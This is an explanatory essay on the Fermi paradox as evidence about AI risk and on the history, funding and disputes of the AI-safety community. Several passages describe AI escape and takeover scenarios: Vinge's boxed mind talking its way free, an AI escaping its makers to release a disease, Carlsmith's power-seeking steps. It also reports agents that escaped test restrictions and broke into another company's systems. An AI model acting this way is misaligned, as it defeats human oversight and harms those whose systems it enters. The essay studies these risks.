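Expanders would also be hard to spot if they travelled almost as fast as their own light. Suppose one sets out from a distance *D* at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, *c*. We could see it coming for

(D/c) × (1/β − 1)

Over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy, the warning time is 100,000 years at half the speed of light, about 1,000 years at 99%, and about 100 years at 99.9%.

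The chance of living in such a period shrinks as the expanders' speed rises. Light from when they set out fills a growing sphere, and the expanders fill a smaller sphere inside it. Someone between the two surfaces could see the expanders but would not yet have met them. If we ignore the expansion of space, this region makes up 1 − β³ of the outer sphere, where β is the expanders' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The share is 88% at half the speed of light and 0.3% at 99.9%. A commenter under Lewis's post concluded that AI might consume one civilisation after another without any young civilisation ever seeing a sign of it. The engineering is uncertain, since nobody in the discussion had a settled way to slow a probe that fast on arrival, and some doubted that it would survive the dust on the way.

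Another commenter pointed out a deeper difficulty. If civilisations were common and expanded at nearly the speed of light, the first of them would have occupied most places where later ones could have arisen. Nearly all civilisations that see no others would therefore live early in the history of the universe. Many stars in our galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun, and fast expansion does not explain why no civilisation from any of them reached Earth before humans evolved.

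Hanson later built a model with colleagues in which humanity is early. It distinguishes quiet civilisations, which stay small, from "grabby" ones, which expand and visibly change what they occupy. A civilisation like ours can arise only where grabby ones have not yet arrived, so we should expect to appear before they reach us. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Once we can see them, it's too late* explains that, if so, a search of the sky could succeed only in the tiny window between the arrival of light from the first expanding civilisation and the arrival of the civilisation itself. Aaronson notes that a reader named Daniel Varga had proposed the same basic idea on his blog in 2008.

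The model can explain the silence without a late filter that kills civilisations at our stage. Its expanding civilisations could be machines that destroyed their makers or societies that flourished alongside their machines, and we would see the same sky either way. But they must be rare enough that none has reached us yet, and in the model much of that rarity comes from hard steps in evolution.

### Perhaps there was nobody to destroy

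In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that we know so little about how life and intelligence begin that we may well be alone in the observable universe. People who use the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess for each factor, but Sandberg and colleagues use the whole range of plausible values.

Suppose conditions are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and that we should expect 1,000 other civilisations if they are favourable and a thousandth of one if they are not. The average is about 500, so somebody who treats it as a prediction will be astonished to find nobody, even though the chance of that was about one half. Finding nobody should make us think that conditions are probably unfavourable, which would explain the absence of other civilisations without any disaster.

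The case for unfavourable conditions often rests on the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some ten billion years. He assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to a star's lifespan. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger planet, and if it normally took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence. He concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve, so most planets run out of time, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

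The chance of completing *k* hard steps by time *t* rises roughly as *t* to the power *k*. On planets that complete them all, the last step therefore comes, on average, *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way through the available time, which is halfway for one step and 80% for four. Carter settled on one or two steps. According to later climate models, complex life on Earth has only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. That puts us 70 to 80% of the way through the available time, which fits a larger number of steps.

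Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject Carter's assumption that nothing would have delayed us. In their model no step was intrinsically hard, but the early Earth could not have supported humans, and perhaps not complex cells or animals either. They concede that the fossil record also fits Carter's model. The five steps that other researchers most often propose, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the even spacing that the hard-steps model predicts. Mills and colleagues say their alternative is testable, but they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

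If they are right, *n* could be much larger than Carter's reasoning suggests. This would not help the case for AI as the filter, because a larger *n* makes silence less likely if destructive AI tends to expand. It would strengthen the case for a late filter that leaves no visible trace, or for a barrier to interstellar travel. Conditions on many planets may also still be developing.

### How much should the silence change our view of AI on Earth?

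The answer depends on how sure we are that other civilisations existed. Suppose we are unsure whether AI destroys half of the civilisations that build it or one in a hundred. Suppose also that a destructive AI expands visibly nine times out of ten, and that we would see no sign of any other outcome. If we knew that 100 civilisations had come before us, the chance of seeing none of them would be 10⁻²⁶ on the pessimistic view and 0.4 on the optimistic one, so we could dismiss the pessimistic view.

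We don't know how many earlier civilisations there were. If we think 100 and none are equally likely, the probability of the pessimistic view falls only from 50% to 42%, because an empty universe would explain the silence no matter how dangerous AI is. Lewis thought the silence should substantially lower the share of existential risk that people attribute to AI, but on these numbers the reduction is small.

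The drop is much larger for anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption, which treats a possible world as more probable the more observers in our position it contains. A world with 100 other civilisations at our stage then gets about a hundred times the weight of a world with only ours. In the example, the probability of the pessimistic view falls to about 2%. Nearly all the probability goes to a universe in which many civilisations reached our stage, AI seldom destroyed them, and something else kept them from spreading.

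Grace had shown that the self-indication principle points to a late filter, and her thesis reports that the two main rival ways of reasoning about one's place in the universe also make future filters larger than we would otherwise think. Hanson, who favoured self-indication, called this result a blow and became more eager to build refuges where people could survive a catastrophe. A commenter under Lewis's post objected that the same principle strongly supports the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which would change the argument almost completely.

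The LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* takes a position close to the one in the last example. It argues that, unless we are unique, some limit must stop civilisations from growing, and that this limit cannot be an AI that consumes resources without end. It concludes that we have little reason to fear the usual AI catastrophe and good reason to fear the Great Filter. This argument depends on the assumption that we are not unique. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, we may well be alone in the observable universe, and the argument then gives no reassurance about AI.

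The absence of visible aliens also could not rule out an AI that killed us and spread no further. Such an AI would be a catastrophe for humanity even if it were very unusual among AIs. If no civilisation came before ours, the sky would look the same whether AI destroys every civilisation that builds it or none. Estimates of the danger on Earth therefore have to rest mainly on evidence about AI systems and the people who build them.

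## How did a community form around the danger of AI?

The people who organised around the danger of AI started from a forecast about computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building it early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

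The idea was already more than a decade old. Muehlhauser (2012) found in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Alan Turing had written in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and that Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1959.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, named the event the singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He conceded that the singularity might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because the computers of 1992 could then fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He wrote that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools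 of rabbits, and he thought human extinction was one possible result if the singularity did come.

Vinge had little faith in safeguards. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour the dangerous version. He also argued that if a government banned the research, somebody else would get there first. Founders of AI companies later acted on a version of this last argument.

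### The mailing lists

Some of Vinge's readers met on the Extropians list, a 1990s email list run by the Extropy Institute. Its members hoped that technology would free people from ageing, death and the limits of their intelligence. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Bostrom, Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, spent two weeks there debating the singularity, including whether humans could understand their successors.

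Eliezer Yudkowsky also took part. In another post that month, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled coming across the idea in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In November 1996, when he was 17, he had told the list in a post headed *Sites* about his essay, which offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

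Yudkowsky soon wanted a narrower forum. In a text headed *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) launched a "Singularitarian" list and reported a complaint that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now. In February 2000 he started another list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". According to an early member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky had argued that most people cannot think coherently about a technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and SL4 was for those who could discuss the most shocking ones. The list had a moderator, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, meant more for advanced topics than for going over the basics again. People who doubted the basics therefore had less reason to stay.

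On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins provided the first funding. The institute, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013, was the first organisation devoted to the danger of AI, but it began as a project to build AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards people.

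### From haste to fear

Yudkowsky had at first seen no danger. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs an argument he held in 1997. Either life has a meaning or it has none. If it has none, every choice is worth the same and the possibility drops out of the calculation. In symbols, let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *G* the gain from building a superintelligence if it does. The expected gain is

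p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG

This is positive whenever *G* is, however small *p* is. Yudkowsky took *G* to be positive because he thought a superintelligence would discover what is right, which humans had failed to do, and act on it. If somebody objected that it might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this would be right or nothing was, so there was no reason to hold back either way. He was also in a hurry because he feared that people would build weapons with nanotechnology first.

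He later thought his mistake had been to assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would inevitably do what is right. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this assumption.

Yudkowsky found the mistake gradually. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how in 2000 it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Atkins, who was paying for the work, would presumably prefer this too, and Yudkowsky did not want to mislead him. So he set out to design a fallback morality for the AI, which forced him to think about how a programmer could specify a morality at all. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need.

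Yudkowsky's strategy changed more slowly than his theory. On January 1, 2000, he had announced a plan in a post headed *SITE* to reach the singularity by 2010 through open-source AI. He had given up the open-source project by 2001, but he admits in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan and still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

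In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 designs and realised that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He had argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking, but he had never believed that such a mistake could happen. He concluded that nobody should go ahead until they knew it was safe, and he stopped saying that he was ready to write code. He lost standing among AGI researchers, who gave people credit for writing programs, or at least for promising to.

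Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, as a lesson in reasoning, and says he does not trust his memory of the 1997 argument. His posts from 1996 and 2000 confirm the early enthusiasm. He had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do, but he still expected one and thought everything depended on it. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan later asked him what he would do if he were in charge. Yudkowsky, who in 1999 had wanted an open-source Manhattan Project to build AI, now described a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could work on AGI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer.

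Bostrom gave a more general reason to put safety before speed. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he accepted that every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a ten-million-year delay would lose less than 1% of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that anyone who cares about those future lives should prefer a small reduction in the risk of extinction to a large gain in speed.

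### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

On SL4, Yudkowsky argued that AGI would be dangerous by default. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* is by one of the many people who came to agree but then found that they could not help. It says they were intelligent enough but reasoned badly and could not see why. Yudkowsky had reached a similar view of his own past. In April 2003 he told the list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them, so the writing that later made him known began partly as a way to find staff.

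That year he published an introduction to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Its main example is a screening test for breast cancer. Suppose that 1% of the women tested have cancer, that the test is positive for 80% of those who have it, and that it is also positive for 9.6% of those who do not. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

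(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Most people, including most doctors, guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is among those tested. Yudkowsky wanted readers to treat all their beliefs as probabilities and to adjust them by a definite amount in response to evidence.

Hanson, who had proposed the Great Filter, launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 with support from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky, the community's founder, became the blog's other main author, and it helped build the community's first large readership. In late 2008 the two debated there whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and this was his central scenario. Hanson rejected it and expected progress to spread among many competing projects, as it had in earlier economic revolutions.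 MIRI later published the debate as a book.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a forum where readers could publish their own posts. Several of its terms for habits of thought spread through the community. To "update" is to change one's confidence when new evidence arrives. To "halt, melt and catch fire" is to stop everything when a basic assumption fails and rethink whatever depended on it, as Yudkowsky believed he should have done in 2001.

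The forum also had a canon, the Sequences, a set of posts that Yudkowsky wrote mostly for Overcoming Bias and completed in April 2009. The posts later became a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. *Rationality Reading Group* shows members working through the book, one part each fortnight. They had by then passed page 1,500 and were discussing "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", which describes how he came to fear AI. Someone reading to learn about bias would encounter the danger of AI as the main example of why bias matters.

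Fiction also drew people to the community. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry reasons like a scientist. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through the serial. MIRI had also started a visiting fellowship in 2009, from which it recruited researchers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also reports that many of the fellows had found MIRI through LessWrong.

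### Into the universities

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where philosophers and scientists could study existential risk. He and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time. In 2012 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

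In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought arguments that had circulated on mailing lists and blogs to a much wider audience, in a scholarly book from a university press. Bostrom set out several routes to superintelligence, argued that the first such system might gain a decisive advantage, and examined ways to control it, most of which he found inadequate. The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates praised it, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In November 2015, the New Yorker published *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom by Khatchadourian (2015).

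Academic AI researchers also began to discuss the problem with people from the community. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tallinn had helped found, brought the two groups together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and university researchers could apply for the money.

### Donors and effective altruism

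The institute was a small charity for most of its first decade. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a fundraiser in the winter of 2005–06 that matched gifts up to $100,000, and then joined its board of advisers. By then it had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In May 2006 the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford University, brought the institute before the public alongside well-known scientists and technologists. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, a serious loss for such a small charity. The institute later recovered part of the money through legal action.

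| Period | Source of the money | Amount for MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Thiel's matching fundraiser | up to $100,000 in matched gifts |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Edwin Evans's matching fundraiser | up to $125,000 in matched gifts |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |

The later sums came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. It grew around 2010 out of charity evaluation and the work of philosophers at Oxford, and at first it dealt mainly with global poverty. Its method of comparing causes could also favour work on existential risk. If a project lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million of today's eight billion people in expectation, even without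 counting future generations. But nobody can measure such a small change in that risk, so the result depends on a guess.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was at first a sharp critic of MIRI. In 2011 he discussed its work with its staff and with Tallinn. In May 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong, arguing that MIRI had not shown its work made a catastrophe less likely. He also thought developers could build AI as a tool that works out answers for people to judge, instead of as an agent that acts on its own.

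Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from late 2011, moved it away from public advocacy and towards mathematical research. MIRI sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012. Karnofsky, MIRI's best-known critic, came to take the danger more seriously. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of his earlier organisation and spent the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He had made AI risk one of its priorities, and it became MIRI's largest funder. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the grants at over $14.7 million by July 2022.

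### The companies

People who accepted the danger disagreed about whether to solve the safety problem before building AGI. A commenter posting as Shane Legg objected under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on doing the harder task first would probably lose the race and have little influence on the future. Yudkowsky answered that the two tasks were one, because most AGI designs were unstable and a sound one had to be friendly from the start. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that building AGI first was worthless unless your plan led to a good outcome.

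In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, aiming to build superintelligence. Legg had known the community for years, and the institute's Canadian branch had given him a prize for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. That August he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where speakers warned of the dangers of superintelligence, and Hassabis used the visit to approach Thiel. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn and Musk also bought shares. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

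The purchase alarmed Musk, who did not want Google to control AGI. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged funding. It promised to develop AI for the benefit of everyone. In a blog post that February, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had praised *Superintelligence* and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and the researcher Dario Amodei for reading drafts of the post. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board.

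Amodei had been close to these discussions since 2011, when he joined the first of Karnofsky's phone calls with Tallinn about the institute. He joined OpenAI in 2016 and led much of its research on large language models. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction and wanted to give safety more weight, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first investment round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also contributed. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a round of $580 million. FTX collapsed that November, and the community lost a large new source of money.

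The companies' founders had other reasons to build AGI, including scientific curiosity and profit, and most of OpenAI's and DeepMind's employees had no ties to LessWrong. But the first funders and several of the founders knew one another through institutions set up to warn about AI. Each new company also relied on reasoning like Legg's, that AGI was coming and that it would be better for careful people to build it. Yudkowsky had rejected this reasoning in 2008 and remained opposed. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave dozens of reasons to expect that the first superintelligence would kill everyone.

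### Who the members were

About 1,200 people answered LessWrong's yearly reader survey in 2012. Roughly nine in ten were men, and their average age was in the late twenties. More of them chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100. Many readers had evidently come for the essays on reasoning without adopting their author's main fear.

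Effective altruism drew a similar but somewhat more mixed group. About 2,500 people answered a 2019 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Around seven in ten were men, half were 28 or younger, and the great majority had a university degree or were studying for one. Global poverty was the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to choose among a few broad areas, the largest group, about four in ten, chose the long-term future and existential risk. Both surveys recruited volunteers largely through the movements' own websites, so they probably describe committed members better than casual readers, and they do not measure the community's total size.

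### Did the Great Filter bring anyone in?

The first members left fairly full accounts of how they joined. Yudkowsky came through Vinge's fiction. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* says that nanobots or cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, probably led its writer to the Extropians. Later recruits came through essays on rationality, the Harry Potter story and effective altruism. None of these accounts mentions the Great Filter.

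Hanson's essay circulated among the same people. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list and on Overcoming Bias, and Bostrom wrote about the filter while running the Future of Humanity Institute. The essay gave them another reason to take existential risk in general seriously, but Grace's and Lewis's objection made it a weak reason to fear AI in particular.

Altman is the clearest case of a founder who connected the two ideas. In his February 2015 blog post, he wrote that one of his favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox was that biological intelligence always creates machine intelligence, which wipes it out and then for some reason makes itself undetectable. Grace's objection applies to the last step, which Altman did not explain. He mentioned the idea in passing and based his case for taking the danger seriously on what machines might soon be able to do.

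## Who belongs to that community today, and on what do its members disagree?

About 1,100 people worked full-time on the safety of advanced AI in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 2025 total did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, forecasting or advocacy. These totals are rough because nobody keeps a register. The 2025 figure comes from finding 113 organisations through web searches and estimating from their websites how many of their staff work on safety. This method misses many teams in China and university researchers who study safety without belonging to a safety group. It also counts some people who mainly do other things. For example, it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where perhaps only a quarter of the work concerns the risks from advanced AI.

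The total probably leaves out many of the AI companies' own safety staff, since it includes only about 105 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe among the more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. Replacing the 105 with her figure raises the total to nearly 1,400. But it is unclear which jobs she counted, and the numbers vary widely by company, with OpenAI reportedly having about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three.

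Outside the companies, Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and METR and Apollo Research test new models for dangerous abilities. The Centre for the Governance of AI works on policy, and the British government has its own AI Security Institute. Of the older institutions, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI wound down most of its technical research the same year and began to campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. ControlAI, an advocacy group that started in 2023, takes a similar message directly to lawmakers.

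### Who pays

Most of the money still comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through the funder that used to be called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety research, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main donors:

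| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

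The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund combines public lists of grants with the funders' own statements and some guesses, and warns that a grant may appear twice if one funder passes money to another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it includes $85 million from a second fund, which covers global catastrophic risks. The 2026 figures are expectations, some with weak support. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its grants in this area. The table leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

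Some funders try to limit their financial ties to the AI industry. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

Very little of the money reaches protest groups. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that public campaigning may be the most underfunded part of the field. Gates founded one such group, and most of the groups in the survey described themselves, so the people making this case for funding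 would benefit from it.

### The protest groups

PauseAI wants governments to agree on a treaty that halts work on the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the movement's first conference, which about 60 volunteers attended in London in June 2025. By autumn 2026 PauseAI had groups in 17 countries.

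Recruitment rises after alarming news about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the restrictions of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, sign-ups to volunteer for PauseAI then doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A sign-up only expresses interest, and fewer people attend protests. About 300 people joined a march past the London offices of several AI companies in February 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports hundreds at another in November.

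Not all marchers fear extinction. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling the February crowd that they had come with different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, and agreed only on slowing down. The size of a march is therefore a poor guide to how many people believe AI may end humanity.

PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience, so some of its supporters left. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and bonded over wanting to take direct action. Reichstadter helped found StopAI, which wants a permanent ban on AGI, and in September 2025 he spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. Pull The Plug, a British group that began in January 2026 and has about 300 members, disrupts industry events.

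An attack on Sam Altman in spring 2026 drew attention to these groups. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. She acknowledges that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has never advocated violence. Her argument is about the effects of the belief, not whether it is true.

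### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold the most pessimistic position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence built with anything like today's methods will kill everyone on Earth.

Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody fully understands how those numbers produce the answers. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also tends to make it pursue goals persistently, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect those goals to be the ones its trainers intended. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and sex because those tastes helped their ancestors pass on their genes. People then invented artificial sweeteners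 and contraception, which let them satisfy the same desires without helping to pass on their genes.

An AI with such unintended goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people live on, and probably no reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how it would win. Anyone playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. They tell one story in which an AI escapes its makers and releases an engineered disease, but their argument does not depend on that story.

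They also don't expect people to learn from failure, because researchers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. The book calls for a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Inspectors would monitor any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, and governments would be prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

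The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, objected in a 2025 review that training differs from evolution in important ways. Evolution had no aim and could not look ahead, whereas developers can choose what a system learns from, test it in situations designed to expose bad goals, look for those goals inside it, and retrain it. The analogy shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not that it nearly always will, or that developers will fail to notice them.

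Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible* (2025), disputes the claim that there will be only one attempt. She argues that the claim relies on a sudden leap in ability, an idea Yudkowsky used to defend at length but the book hardly argues for. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study the failures of each generation and use it to help check the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress must eventually produce a first system that could take over, and that success with weaker systems does not guarantee success with that one.

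Gradual progress makes that last step smaller, but how much this helps depends on whether a capable system would reveal its goals while people could still correct it. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support to both sides. OpenAI's safeguards failed in a way the company had not foreseen, but people stopped the agents and could study what went wrong.

### The case for building carefully

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known person who takes the danger seriously and builds advanced AI anyway. He differs from Yudkowsky on one premise, since he thinks researchers can solve the safety problem step by step while they build more capable systems. Anthropic argues that it needs access to the most advanced models to study their dangers.

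But this premise supports safety research at least as much as a race between companies. To justify joining the race, Amodei also needs to believe that others will build AGI if careful developers hold back. Someone who thinks that safety is achievable and that governments could enforce a pause has good reason to want one, because it would give researchers more time. PauseAI's leaders add that believing nobody can stop the race is partly self-fulfilling, since it discourages people from trying. Developers may also overestimate how careful they are, since they have money and prestige at stake.

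Nielsen (2026) raises a different objection in *Which Future?*, one that applies even if a careful company succeeds in controlling its own AI. He sees the main danger as superintelligence speeding up the discovery of cheap and extremely destructive technologies, with an AI that escapes control as just one case. Understanding how viruses evade the immune system, for example, is useful for both gene therapy and weapons. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model of biology, left out of its training data the viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells. Nielsen thinks others could easily undo this safeguard by training the model further, because it was released openly. One company's safeguards would do little to stop somebody else from building a system without them, and society would have to defend itself through institutions that change slowly. Nielsen does not try to calculate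 the chance of extinction, and he presents his diagrams of accelerating danger as aids to intuition.

### A small or distant risk

Other members accept that AI could cause an existential catastrophe but consider this unlikely. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope estimated the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more influence over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can read and adjust every connection in its network and can reward or penalise its behaviour millions of times. They differ from Amodei in assuming that ordinary training will usually produce the intended goals, so dangerous failures would be rare.

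Hanson still rejects the scenario he and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, in which a single AI suddenly takes over. In 2023 he argued that this would require many unlikely things to happen together, and that gradual change would give people time to respond to problems as they appear. His objection has less force against Nielsen's worry that AI could discover dangerous technologies, because many competing systems could also discover them.

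### What a p(doom) figure measures

People in the community often sum up their view as a p(doom), their personal probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed his working in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of six conditions, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

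1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people use seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
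5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

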